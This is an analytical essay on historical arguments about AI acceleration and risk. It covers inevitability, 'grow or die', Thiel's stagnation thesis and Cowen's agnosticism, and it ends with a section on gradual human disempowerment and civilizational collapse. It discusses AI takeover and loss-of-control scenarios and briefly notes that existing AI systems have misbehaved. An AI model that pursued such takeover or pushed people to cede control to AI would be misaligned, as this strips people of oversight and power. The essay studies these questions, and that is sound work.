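Andreessen, who dismisses fears of AI as a moral panic, also argues for building it faster. He and other accelerationists rest much of their case on two beliefs about history: that nobody can stop a technology once the conditions for it are in place, and that a society decays when it stops growing. The second belief would make slowing AI down more dangerous than AI itself. The two beliefs are in tension, because if fear of science has held back the West for fifty years, then societies can stop a technology.

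### Land's runaway process

The British philosopher Nick Land holds the most extreme view of inevitability. In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, Land (2017) describes capitalism as a positive feedback loop in which trade and industry stimulate each other. It lacks the negative feedback that a thermostat uses to correct any drift from a set temperature. In his account, the process has no purpose beyond its own growth, and mankind is "its temporary host, not its master".

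Land's sources are mostly on the left. Marx supported free trade in an 1848 speech because he expected it to hasten revolution, and in 1972 the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari suggested that the revolutionary path might be to "accelerate the process". In 2013 Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams proposed an anti-capitalist version of accelerationism. Land thinks this can't work, because he defines anything that reliably speeds society up as capital. This definition makes his claim impossible to refute, but it isn't evidence about what governments can do.

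Feedback loops can also be easier to stop than Land implies. A microphone too close to its loudspeaker howls because the sound gets a little louder each time it goes round the loop, and turning the volume down slightly stops the howl. Suppose each round of investment is 5% larger than the one before. After fifty rounds, investment is more than eleven times its original size. If taxes, strikes and regulations take away a tenth of each round, investment shrinks by 5.5% per round, and after fifty rounds about 6% of the original amount is left.

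Land's better argument is that nobody will act in time to slow the acceleration. Decisions take time, events are speeding up, and he sees "an implosion of social decision-making capability". His case for inevitability therefore depends on institutions declining as well as on a runaway economy. He overstates the decline. In March 2020, governments that had hesitated over Covid closed schools, borders and much of the economy within a few weeks.

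Land doesn't claim that the process will be good for people, so someone who expects AI to end humanity could accept almost all of his essay.

### The stream and the valley

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) also argue for inevitability, with better evidence and a much more cheerful tone. They founded Mechanize, an American company that wants to automate all work. They compare humanity to a stream that barriers can delay but not stop from reaching the valley floor. They argue that people discover the "tech tree" rather than design it, because each invention depends on earlier ones, as the telescope depended on ground lenses. They also argue that somebody will build AI agents that replace workers, because these will be more useful than tools that assist them.

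This is technological determinism, which can be strong or weak. According to strong determinism, physics and economic incentives determine which technologies appear, in what order, and what they do to society, whatever anyone decides. According to weak determinism, physics and incentives strongly influence all this, but people can still change the timing, the design, who develops a technology first, and sometimes whether it appears at all. Barnett and colleagues mostly write as strong determinists, and expect roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order "regardless of what choices we make now". But they concede that people may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use, which matters a great deal to someone who wants ten more years of safety research before anyone builds superintelligence.

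Their main evidence is simultaneous invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany both had jet engines running by April 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The sociologist Robert Merton thought such multiple discoveries were the normal pattern, and that discoveries made only once needed explaining. As a recent example, Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 became available only around 2020. OpenAI trained it two years later.

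These cases show that no single inventor is indispensable. They are much weaker evidence about whether a society can refuse an invention, because the rival inventors usually worked in societies that wanted it. Hall and Héroult could both expect to sell cheap aluminium, and Britain and Germany were both rearming.

Suppose ten teams each have a 10% chance per year of making some invention. The expected wait is about eighteen months. Losing one team adds five weeks, while a rule that stops nine of them raises the wait to ten years. Simultaneous inventions are good evidence that losing one team hardly matters, but they are no evidence about the effect of a rule that binds nearly all of them.

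Barnett and colleagues also point to societies that developed separately. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had irrigation, street grids, currency and tax officials, after more than 10,000 years apart from the Old World. These similarities suggest that some problems have few good solutions. But the Aztecs had no iron tools, guns or ocean-going ships, and the Spanish and their local allies destroyed the empire within two years. The Aztecs might have invented all three eventually, but even if the order of inventions is fixed, a society that falls behind can be destroyed before it catches up.

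### Technologies that people delayed or refused

Barnett and colleagues answer the obvious counterexamples. The United States nearly stopped building nuclear power stations, but it could burn coal and gas instead. Governments have kept scientists from cloning people, but cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage, and it has been feasible for only about one generation. They argue that the true test is a technology with unique and overwhelming advantages, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite efforts to limit them. Attempts to control the printing press, Britain's industrial machinery and strong encryption also failed.

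This rule is plausible, but its defenders can explain away any refusal by saying afterwards that the advantages were too small or too slow. Nuclear weapons are a fairer test because everyone knew their advantages beforehand. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have them by the 1970s. Only nine have them today, although Japan, Germany, Sweden and several others could have built them long ago. Barnett and colleagues could reply that American protection gave Germany and Japan a substitute. But governments created that substitute deliberately, and they usually control weapons through alliances and treaties. Less encouragingly, none of the five countries that had tested a bomb by 1964 has given it up.

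Societies can delay a technology for a long time without refusing it permanently. No press in the Ottoman Empire printed a Turkish book in Arabic script until 1729, nearly three centuries after Gutenberg, though historians disagree about how much official hostility contributed to the delay. American controls on encryption collapsed within five years, the shortest delay among Mechanize's examples, but five years would be a very long time in AI.

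AI should also be easier to delay than encryption was. Anyone could copy encryption software, but training a leading model takes large numbers of advanced chips. Most of these chips come from one Taiwanese manufacturer, and governments can restrict them. Once a developer releases a trained model, though, it spreads as easily as any other software.

Accelerationists disagree about nuclear power. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) calls the failure to build it perhaps the most catastrophic mistake the West has made in his lifetime. He recalls President Nixon's plan for 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000, a year when the United States had about a hundred reactors. If Andreessen is right, a rich country gave up most of a very valuable technology for decades, which is hard to reconcile with Mechanize's stream metaphor for inevitable technological progress. Barnett and colleagues think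 coal and gas were nearly as good, in which case the failure wasn't much of a catastrophe.

### Why the inevitable needs recruits

The Mechanize essay ends with a job advertisement for software engineers who want to "help accelerate the inevitable". This raises the question of why an inevitable outcome needs help. The best answer is that when it happens and who leads may still be undecided.

Timing matters to Barnett and colleagues because they expect automation to bring cures that greatly lengthen billions of lives. In the example of ten teams, the tenth team brings the invention forward by only five weeks, but that could justify a career if the cures also arrived that much sooner.

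It also matters which countries lead in a technology. Ming China ended its great voyages across the Indian Ocean in the 1430s. Ocean travel developed without it, and Portuguese ships reached China in the 1510s. The Ming decision affected which countries controlled the sea routes.

Both answers make sense of the job advertisement but weaken strong determinism. If it matters who leads, then different leaders would make different choices, and how AI arrives depends at least partly on those choices. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, argues that people can use this freedom for "differential" development, speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objects that Mechanize ignores the possibility that humanity could become better at acting together, which he thinks is already happening. His reply replaces Mechanize's historical premise with another,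 a rather hopeful form of linear progress. *Human Agency at Stake* accepts that automation is inevitable but denies that this is what limits human agency.

Some leading developers also talk as if they can choose how AI develops. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

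The proposal is decent evidence that the two men think developers can choose AI's course, because people who believed that nothing could change it would have little reason to propose limits. But proposing limits takes little commitment, and agreed limits might suit a company that is already ahead. The proposal also gives little reason to expect an agreement to hold, particularly since OpenAI can't bind its rivals.

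### Grow or die

Andreessen borrows the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Land but reverses its meaning, insisting that the machine serves people, who will always be the masters of technology. He also adopts Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, and defines accelerationism as the deliberate effort to ensure the law is fulfilled. If the law depends on that effort, it does not describe something inevitable. Near the end he quotes the physicist David Deutsch's view that the future is open. He therefore believes in linear progress but is not a determinist, because he thinks people can wreck that progress.

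Marc Andreessen's urgency comes from his claim that societies, "like sharks, grow or die". He argues that a society that stops growing falls into zero-sum thinking, then internal fighting, collapse and death. In his account, growth can come only from population, natural resources and technology. He concludes that it must now come from technology, because populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources have limits.

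Historical evidence counts against the strong form of this claim. Output per person barely grew for most of the past ten thousand years, and some societies lasted for centuries anyway. Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns grew slowly and had more than two hundred years of internal peace. Modern Japan has grown by less than 1% a year on average since the early 1990s, and it is still rich, orderly and democratic.

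In *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005), the economist Benjamin Friedman made the milder, more defensible claim that people tend to become more tolerant and democratic when living standards rise, and less so when they stall. Germany in the early 1930s is the usual cautionary example. This is a good reason to want growth, but it doesn't follow that AI should advance as fast as possible.

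### Thiel's fifty years of decline

Peter Thiel, an American investor who co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir, begins his argument with decline. In a 2011 essay discussed in Reason's *The Future Has Been Called Off, Says Venture Capitalist Peter Thiel*, he argued that technological progress should make people more prosperous, so flat incomes suggest that progress has slowed. In a 2025 interview with The Spectator, *I’ve been allergic to AI for a long time*, he dated the slowdown to the 1970s, with exceptions for computers, the internet and perhaps AI. He thinks the deeper cause was a delayed reaction to nuclear weapons, which frightened people into regulating and slowing down science.

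The evidence for stagnation is mixed. American productivity growth fell after about 1973, apart from a burst around 2000. But average income per person kept rising, so flat pay for typical workers may have more to do with who received the gains. *Flying Cars, AI, and Peter Thiel’s Myth of Stagnation* (2025) objects that digital technology has also transformed physical industries, including farming and drug discovery. It also rejects Thiel's comparison with Rome, arguing that a lack of new inventions did not cause the western empire's fall. Andreessen describes an upward spiral that has run for hundreds of years and produced the highest living standards ever by 2019, which is hard to reconcile with Thiel's account.

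Thiel is a reluctant supporter of AI. He told The Spectator that it would probably replace more labour than it assisted, and that a few companies might capture most of the returns. But if there is no other source of growth, he said, "we would be out of our minds not to take it". In an earlier interview, the Hoover Institution's *Apocalypse Now* (2024), he accepted that new technologies are dangerous but thought zero growth was more so, because people fighting over a fixed pie turn nasty and their politics become authoritarian.

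Thiel also puts this argument in religious terms. In a September 2025 lecture, according to recordings that SpaceDaily quotes, he described the modern Antichrist, the final tyrant of Christian prophecy, as "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". He gave the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky as examples. *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that Thiel sees such campaigners as unwitting helpers of a future tyrant, who could use their treaties and regulations.

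Thiel told the Hoover Institution's interviewer that the Antichrist would take power by talking constantly about Armageddon and promising peace and safety. The underlying political argument is that a world government able to stop anyone from building dangerous AI would have to monitor every keystroke, and no outside power would be left to check it. *EA as Antichrist*, a summary of Thiel's views, adds that the tyrant's global state would be stagnant and that AI is the only promising technology for avoiding stagnation.

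Thiel explicitly rejects the cyclical view. In *Voyages to the End of the World* (First Things, 2025), he and Sam Wolfe contrast the Greek historian Thucydides, whose lessons were supposed to be timeless, with the biblical prophet Daniel, who described events that happen once. A follower of Thucydides might compare Athens and Sparta to China and America, while a follower of Daniel would notice that neither Athens nor Sparta had nuclear weapons. In their later First Things essay, *The Pope and the Antichrist*, they affirm that the world has a beginning and an end. Thiel's view of history is therefore close to Augustine's, a single line of unrepeatable events, but it adds a modern decline. Fortune (2026) reports that he treats stagnation as one sign that the modern era is ending.

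If we ignore the theology, Thiel is comparing two existential catastrophes, since a world tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would count as one. The comparison is reasonable, and anyone who proposes global controls on AI should have to make it. But he fears tyranny more because nobody else worries about it. That would be a reason to study the danger, but it doesn't show that the danger is likely. Some people do worry about it, including MacAskill, whose idea of value lock-in covers it.

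Thiel also assumes too quickly that regulation leads to world government. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which restricts gases that destroy the ozone layer, now binds every country and did not require a global police state. Limited treaties like this are the obvious candidate for the third way he wants between Antichrist and Armageddon.

Lichtenberg complains that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel. The resemblance is a good reason to check Thiel's argument, but it doesn't refute the argument. Lichtenberg's better complaint is that nobody can discuss the details of a regulation in good faith after calling its supporters helpers of the Antichrist.

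### Cowen's plunge and Alexander's starship

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, the American economist Tyler Cowen (2023) argues that most Americans have lived all their lives in a bubble "outside of history", with their country dominant and no radical change in technology. He argues that AI will end that calm. This is a punctuated view of history, in which sudden change interrupts stable periods, and it accepts neither a fixed future nor a forecast of decline.

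Cowen argues that nobody can predict what follows such a break in history. No one at the beginning of printing foresaw the scientific revolution, the wars of religion or the writings of Lenin and Hitler, yet he thinks anyone replaying history would still choose to have the press. He therefore recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI, which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as a distant possibility. He also believes the old calm is ending anyway, sees no prospect of international cooperation, and would rather America led than China, so he concludes that "we should take the plunge". A column in Advisor Perspectives (2023) makes the same argument about electricity, saying that it also had misuses but that even slowing it down would have been a mistake.

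Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that it is a fallacy to argue that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. If astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the earth, nobody would know what to expect, but that would hardly be a reason to relax. Someone could list a hundred things the aliens might want, count extinction as only one of them, and estimate the risk at 1%. The method is worthless because a longer list would make the estimate even smaller.

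Alexander also considers the reference class of major inventions, none of which has killed humanity. But he counts about a dozen occasions on which a more intelligent human species succeeded an earlier one and wiped it out, which suggests a risk near 100%. The fossil record is less clear-cut, since *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* overlapped for hundreds of thousands of years. He argues that either choice of reference class needs a defence, and Cowen gives none. Alexander himself estimated the risk of extinction at 33%.

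Alexander is right that uncertainty doesn't imply safety. But his rule that a person who knows nothing about a statement should give it a 50% chance has the same defect as the list of alien motives, because the result depends on how the possibilities are divided. The chance of extinction is 50% if the future is divided into extinction and survival, but a third if it is divided into extinction, stagnation and prosperity.

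He also mostly passes over Cowen's better argument, which is that if going ahead and holding back are equally unpredictable, their unknown effects cancel out, and people should decide what to do based on the benefits they can already see.

This argument works only if people learn nothing by waiting. Suppose AI is equally likely to be harmless or to carry a 20% risk of catastrophe, and nobody knows which. Success has a value of 100, catastrophe −700, and a few years' delay −5. Going ahead now is worth 100 if AI is harmless and −60 if it isn't, or 20 on average. That is better than the 0 from giving up AI, so Cowen would be right to go ahead. But if people learn during the delay which case is true, they can go ahead in the harmless case, for 95, and stop in the other, for −5. Waiting is then worth 45 on average.

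People in 1450 would have learned little about the wars of religion by debating the printing press for another decade. AI researchers are in a better position because they can test existing systems, some of which have already misbehaved. For Our Posterity's *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* adds that Cowen had also called recent AI progress unpredictable, but some people predicted it correctly, and they are the ones who worry about controlling AI. Their success in predicting capabilities counts against radical agnosticism, though it doesn't prove that they are right about catastrophe.

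### What a year's delay would cost

Andreessen writes that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and calls these preventable deaths "a form of murder". About 60 million people die each year. If AI would prevent half of those deaths as soon as it arrived, which is a generous assumption, a year's delay would lead to 30 million more deaths, or about 0.4% of the world's population. The delay would still save lives on balance if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points.

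The grow-or-die premise raises that threshold. Suppose each extra year of stagnation carries a 1% chance of a collapse that kills a quarter of humanity. That adds 20 million expected deaths, and the threshold rises to about 0.6 points. The substitution test replaces this premise with ordinary progress, in which growth continues without AI:

| If a year's delay lowers extinction risk | Grow or die (0.6 points needed) | Ordinary progress (0.4 points needed) |
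|---|---|---|
| from 10% to 9% | Delay | Delay |
| from 5% to 4.5% | Don't delay | Delay |
| from 0.5% to 0.45% | Don't delay | Don't delay |

With these invented figures, the view of history matters only in the middle row. The conclusion that nobody should slow AI down depends mostly on how dangerous AI is and how much safer a year of research would make it. The view of history would matter in more cases if stagnation were much deadlier. A 5% annual chance of collapse would raise the threshold to about 1.6 points, but nothing in Japan's recent experience suggests a risk that high.

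The conclusion that nobody can stop AI depends much more on history. It follows directly from strong determinism. Under weak determinism, a few countries acting alone probably can't stop AI for good, but a wider agreement might delay it for years. Even strong determinism doesn't support going faster. If no rule can delay AI, a rule meant to delay it is useless, but it also can't cause deaths by delaying cures. Andreessen's charge of murder can therefore be true only if AI isn't inevitable.

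Cowen's advice is also weaker if the calm he describes would have continued without AI, because a pause would then preserve something worth having. His doubts about cooperation are harder to dismiss. A country that slows down alone risks repeating Ming China's mistake, losing its lead while giving the world very little extra time. A joint slowdown would avoid that, but only if each country could check that the others were not secretly training larger models.

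## Slow loss of control and the fall of civilizations

Thiel fears that a society without new technology will decline, while other writers fear that AI will cause the decline by taking over work and decisions until people can no longer control their societies. This could happen without any machine seizing power, and each step may look useful at the time. Many societies have fallen, but humanity has always carried on, so anyone who calls such a decline an existential catastrophe has to explain why this one would be permanent.

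### Bostrom's four futures

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) sorts possible futures into four families. Humanity could die out. Civilization could repeatedly collapse and recover. Technology could level off near or somewhat above its present level. Or humanity could become "posthuman", by which Bostrom means any radical change in the human condition, such as a population above a trillion or a life expectancy above 500 years.

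He treats a global collapse as very different from extinction, because survivors could rebuild. He calls such a collapse "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". He finds it hard to think of a plausible collapse in which people survive but can never rebuild.

Bostrom also argues that an unbroken pattern of collapse and recovery becomes less likely over longer periods. Whatever causes the collapses would have to bring down every advanced civilization, including those that have studied earlier failures, without ever killing everyone. If each cycle has some chance of ending in extinction or in a breakthrough to the posthuman level, the pattern will eventually break "with probability one". He allows an exception if the chance of a break shrinks towards zero fast enough.

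The exception matters more than it seems to. If *p*ₙ is the chance that cycle number *n* is the last, the chance that the pattern outlasts *N* cycles is

(1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ), with *n* running up to *N*

As *N* grows, this falls to zero only if the chances add up to infinity.

| Chance that a cycle is the last | Pattern outlasts 100 cycles | Pattern lasts for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 1% every time | 37% | 0% |
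| 10%, then 10% divided by 2, 3, 4 and so on | 59% | 0% |
| 10%, then half as much each time | 81% | 81% |

The last row could happen if each civilization used up coal and rich ores, so that later ones got less far and had less chance of either escaping the cycle or destroying themselves. But natural disasters set a minimum chance of extinction in each cycle, about 0.1% for a thousand-year cycle on Ord's estimate. With that minimum, the chances add up to infinity, so Bostrom's conclusion holds.

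Bostrom's argument holds only over immense periods, however. With a 0.1% chance of extinction per cycle, the pattern has an even chance of lasting almost 700,000 years. A cyclical view could therefore be right over any period people are likely to plan for, even though it eventually fails. The argument also doesn't settle whether the cycle ends well. If each cycle has a 9% chance of a lasting breakthrough and a 1% chance of extinction, 90% of histories end well, however many collapses come first.

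Bostrom thinks a plateau could last longer than a cycle, because a very stable political system might prevent change through surveillance and control of the population. He still considers a plateau unlikely, since a decision to stop developing technology would have to bind every country and underground group for tens of thousands of years, and any system able to enforce that might itself change the human condition beyond recognition. The most discussed account of AI as decline describes a similar outcome, a stable order in which people no longer have much influence.

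### How people could become unnecessary

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that societies serve people largely because societies need people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can fill these roles better and more cheaply, much of the pressure to treat people well disappears. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what the company or ministry running it wanted. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough.

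A firm that keeps people in jobs AI does better will lose business to firms that don't. As wages become a smaller share of income, companies earn less by serving households and more by serving other companies. They invest the profits in more AI, which replaces more workers. People could live on dividends or on taxes paid by AI companies. That might work well, but it would make them depend much more on the state. If the government stopped protecting them, people who live entirely on dividends or benefits would lose all their income and, unlike workers who lose their savings, would have no wages to live on.

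Culture has a similar loop. For most of history, ideas could spread only through people, so ideas that ruined the communities holding them tended to disappear with those communities. AI systems can write, teach and keep people company, and they can pass ideas to one another. Ideas that are bad for people could therefore spread widely, including the idea that people should hand over more decisions to AI. People would still choose what to read and whom to talk to, but gambling apps show how poorly such choices can protect them.

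Taxes on individual incomes and payrolls supply more than four fifths of American federal revenue, which gives the government a reason to keep people healthy, educated and employed. Kulveit and colleagues think a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens. Oil states offer some evidence for this. Equatorial Guinea became rich from oil in the 1990s, while most of its people stayed poor under a president who had taken power in 1979. But Norway found oil in 1969 and remained one of the world's most democratic countries. It already had strong institutions when the money arrived, so having them first may matter more than the source of revenue.

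The loops also reinforce one another. Companies that control AI can influence what people believe and which laws pass, and those laws can then favour the companies. A commenter on *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, describes how this encourages specialists to make the mistake of assuming that a field they know less well will solve the problem. For example, an economist may expect the government to redistribute income, while a political scientist expects a prosperous public to keep the government honest.

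Another commenter there asks why modern economies already support so many people who contribute nothing to production. It is a good question, since most governments don't abandon children, pensioners and the many disabled people who do not work. But these people have relatives who work, and most workers expect to grow old. If nobody worked, people would still have family ties, but they could no longer threaten to strike on their relatives' behalf. They could still vote, and the main uncertainty in the whole argument is how much influence that would give them.

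### Harms that add up

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) describes a decline that ends in collapse instead of a stable order. She contrasts "decisive" risk, in which a superintelligent system causes a sudden catastrophe, with "accumulative" risk, in which smaller harms weaken society until a shock makes it collapse. Earlier writers usually treated these smaller harms, such as disinformation and mass surveillance, as AI ethics problems and discussed them separately from extinction.

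Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people own more than 70% of the world's wealth. Convincing fakes have made public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, and riots follow. Governments can't cooperate because nobody trusts anyone, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

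Kasirzadeh describes feedback loops in the same areas as Kulveit and colleagues. In the economy, the gains from AI go mostly to people who already have the resources to adapt, and automated trading systems destabilize markets by reacting to one another. In culture, each successful manipulation makes people easier to manipulate. In politics, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance, which weakens democracy further.

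She considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, as Covid showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. This is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but not to expect it to be permanent. World output fell by about 3% in 2020 and passed its previous level the following year. She defines an accumulative catastrophe as one that ends in "unrecoverable collapse", but her example explains only how a collapse could happen, not why it would be unrecoverable.

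The two accounts therefore have different weak points. Kulveit and colleagues have to explain why people can't take back control of a world that keeps working without them in charge. Kasirzadeh describes a world that stops working, so she has to explain why the survivors can't rebuild it.

### Where is the resistance?

The Czech philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts leave out conflict. He argues that their feedback loops only reinforce the danger, so society slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". He calls this technological determinism and thinks history makes it implausible. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Today's skilled workers may be better at organizing. Hollywood writers, for example, went on strike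 in 2023 and won limits on how studios use AI.

Jedlička expects AI to set people whose living depends on it against people who have lost work or independence. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to develop at different speeds because their institutions differ, which makes a single worldwide outcome less likely. Fear of a coming superintelligence could itself cause what he calls a "social singularity", an upheaval large enough to redirect or stop AI before anyone builds a superintelligence.

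He is right that slow losses of power usually involve a fight. The British monarchy is a natural comparison for people who keep their formal authority but lose their real power. Laws still pass in the king's name, though he decides almost nothing. Yet the monarchy's loss of power involved a civil war, the execution of Charles I in 1649 and the overthrow of James II in 1688.

Jedlička says the rioters he discusses mostly had a short-lived effect, which understates his own case. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded in *Captain Swing* (1969) that threshing machines did not return on the old scale. The textile workers were much less successful. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death, the government sent thousands of troops, and the textile machines remained in use.

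His claim that the loops run only one way is also unfair to Kasirzadeh. She draws her path to collapse as a zigzag because she expects partial recoveries. She includes resistance to surveillance, although in her account resistance only provokes more surveillance, and she says researchers still need to find the point at which corrective feedback can no longer contain a crisis. She hasn't, however, shown that corrective feedback will fail.

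Kulveit and colleagues also answer that AI could give states so much influence over culture and behaviour that people would find it harder to organize, and that an AI-equipped security force could keep a revolution from succeeding. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) adds a chain of causes in which public outrage over the wrong issues makes human deliberation look inefficient, so institutions delegate more to AI. People then lose the skills they no longer use, and eventually they can't challenge the system. Each link is plausible, but Sahoo presents them as if they followed automatically. If each of the four links had an 80% chance of holding given that the earlier ones held, the whole chain would hold only 41% of the time.

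*preconditions of gradual disempowerment* questions Kulveit and colleagues' starting assumption that today's institutions serve people well enough for corrective feedback to work. If they overestimate how well institutions serve people, then people have less control to lose, but also weaker means of defending it.

Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. About 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Chenoweth later found that only about a third of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded since 2010. When campaigns succeed, it is often because soldiers or police refuse to obey, as troops in Petrograd did in February 1917. Robots might always obey, which would remove one of the most important ways unarmed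 people have beaten armed governments. Jedlička's historical cases all come from a time when rulers depended on people to enforce their orders.

Speed also matters, because people have more reason to revolt as they lose control but less ability to succeed. Suppose control passes from people to AI at a steady pace, and over that period the yearly chance of a serious revolt rises from zero to 10% while a revolt's chance of success falls from 100% to zero. The chance that at least one revolt succeeds is then 49% if the transfer takes forty years, 15% if it takes ten, and 5% if it takes three. A LessWrong commenter who finds the argument of Kulveit and colleagues convincing complains that "gradual" sounds like decades, when the process could take from a few months to several years. If it is that fast, Jedlička's objection is much weaker.

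His point about different regions helps his case at the slower speed. If three blocs each had that 49% chance and their fates were independent, there would be an 86% chance that people stayed in control in at least one. But their fates would not be fully independent, since a bloc that kept people in charge might fall behind its rivals economically or militarily. Jedlička concedes that suppressing an uprising can fix a society's path permanently, and that people could lose control of a superior AI for good. He has shown that a smooth decline is unlikely, but not that a permanent one is.

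### Kemp on unequal societies

In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Luke Kemp, an existential risk researcher at Cambridge, surveys the rise and fall of more than 400 societies over five thousand years. He uses "Goliath" for a society that a few people dominate by force. Goliaths grow where resources such as grain are easy to seize and store, a small group can monopolize weapons, and the land makes it difficult to leave. The curse is inequality, because elites compete for status and take more from everyone else until the society is too corrupt and divided to survive a drought, an invasion or an epidemic.

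Joseph Tainter, whose work Bostrom summarizes, explained collapse differently. He argued that societies solve problems by adding officials, armies and infrastructure, and that each addition eventually takes more resources than it brings in. Kemp's account, which emphasizes inequality, better explains why ordinary people often did not defend their rulers. But it is less useful for predicting collapse. Almost every large state in history has been very unequal, including those that lasted for centuries, so inequality alone can't explain why a collapse came in one century and not another.

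Kemp also worked on a 2023 study, led by the ecologist Marten Scheffer, of how long hundreds of premodern states lasted. A state's risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries after its foundation and then levelled off. This partly supports Ibn Khaldun's view that dynasties weaken with age. It fits less well with Spengler's comparison of cultures to plants, because states that survived their first two centuries did not become steadily more likely to end.

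Kemp doesn't think collapse was always bad. Skeletons suggest that people in western Europe grew taller after Rome fell, perhaps because they paid less tax and lived in less crowded places. He expects the next collapse to be far worse, because states now have nuclear weapons and few people know how to grow their own food. He blames most of the danger on a few powerful groups, including technology companies. AI fits his conditions for a Goliath very well. Companies can gather and store data as rulers once stored grain, and a few people could monopolize an army of drones more easily than any earlier weapon.

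Taken alone, his curse gives some reason to hope that domination through AI would not be permanent, because it implies that an unequal AI regime would also decay from within. But that decay comes from hungry subjects, disloyal soldiers and quarrelling heirs, and a regime whose workers and soldiers were machines might escape most of it.

### Hanson on cultural drift

Robin Hanson, who expects growth to come in jumps, also worries about decline. In *Beware Cultural Drift* (2024), he argues that humanity used to have many small cultures, which changed slowly and often failed, and that wars, famines and epidemics weeded out harmful customs. Today a few large cultures are merging into one, their values change quickly, and very little weeds out the mistakes. Competition removes companies whose cultures go bad, but it can't correct a world culture that has no rivals.

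Hanson's main evidence is falling fertility. The United Nations projects that world population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s and then shrink. Hanson expects innovation to fall with it because he thinks, as Kremer did, that larger populations produce more ideas. If women average 1.5 children, the population eventually halves about every sixty years. If innovation is proportional to population, all the innovation after the peak adds up to only about 87 years at the peak rate, however long people survive.

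Hanson predicts that small religious groups with many children will eventually replace the dominant culture, somewhat as Christians did in Rome. The number of Amish in North America rose from about 178,000 in 2000 to about 400,000 in 2024, doubling roughly every twenty years. At that rate, they would outnumber today's entire world population in about three centuries. Von Foerster's doomsday formula is a reason to distrust such extrapolations, but Hanson could be right about the direction of change even if the Amish grow much less than that.

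This is a cyclical view, because one civilization declines and another replaces it. The change would be a great loss to people who value science and individual freedom, but not an existential catastrophe. Hanson thinks AI that can do most human jobs could prevent the economic decline if it arrives early enough. But AI might make the cultural problem worse. If ideas no longer need human communities to survive, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, then even the Amish method of weeding out bad customs stops working.

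### Would civilization recover?

MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that civilization would probably recover from a catastrophe that killed 99% of humanity. That would leave about 80 million people, far more than lived on earth when farming began. Libraries and tools would survive in many places, as would crops improved by thousands of years of breeding. Farming also began independently in several parts of the world, so it doesn't seem to depend on a lucky accident.

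One of his examples is Hiroshima, where a limited rail service ran the day after the atomic bomb fell, 30% of homes had power within two weeks, and the population returned to its former level within about a decade. This recovery is weak evidence about a global collapse, since help and settlers came from the rest of Japan. The Black Death is a better comparison because it killed perhaps a third to a half of Europeans and no undamaged region came to their aid. Governments and universities mostly survived, though the population took about two centuries to recover.

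The historical record has no close match for a global collapse, which is the case that matters here. As Bostrom points out, every past collapse was local, and other advanced societies could take up where the failed one left off. Four hundred local collapses are therefore good evidence that humanity survives local collapses, but very little evidence that it would survive a global one. Recovering industry is also less certain than recovering farming, because the Industrial Revolution happened only once and ran on coal that was easy to dig up. MacAskill treats the loss of that coal as a serious obstacle to a second industrial revolution, and as a reason to leave some in the ground.

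The chance of recovery can matter more than the chance of collapse. Suppose this century carries a 10% risk of a global collapse from which humanity recovers 95% of the time, and a 1% risk of an AI takeover from which it never recovers. The takeover is a tenth as likely, but it contributes 1% to existential risk and the collapse only 0.5%. But if the collapse would kill half the people alive today, it accounts for 400 million expected deaths among them, five times as many as the 1% risk of a takeover that kills everyone.

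A recovered civilization would also face the same dangers again. Its engineers would probably rediscover computing and then have to decide what to do about AI. Their odds would be better than the first time only if the survivors remembered what went wrong. Otherwise, humanity would have lost centuries without improving its chances.

### Adding resistance or recovery

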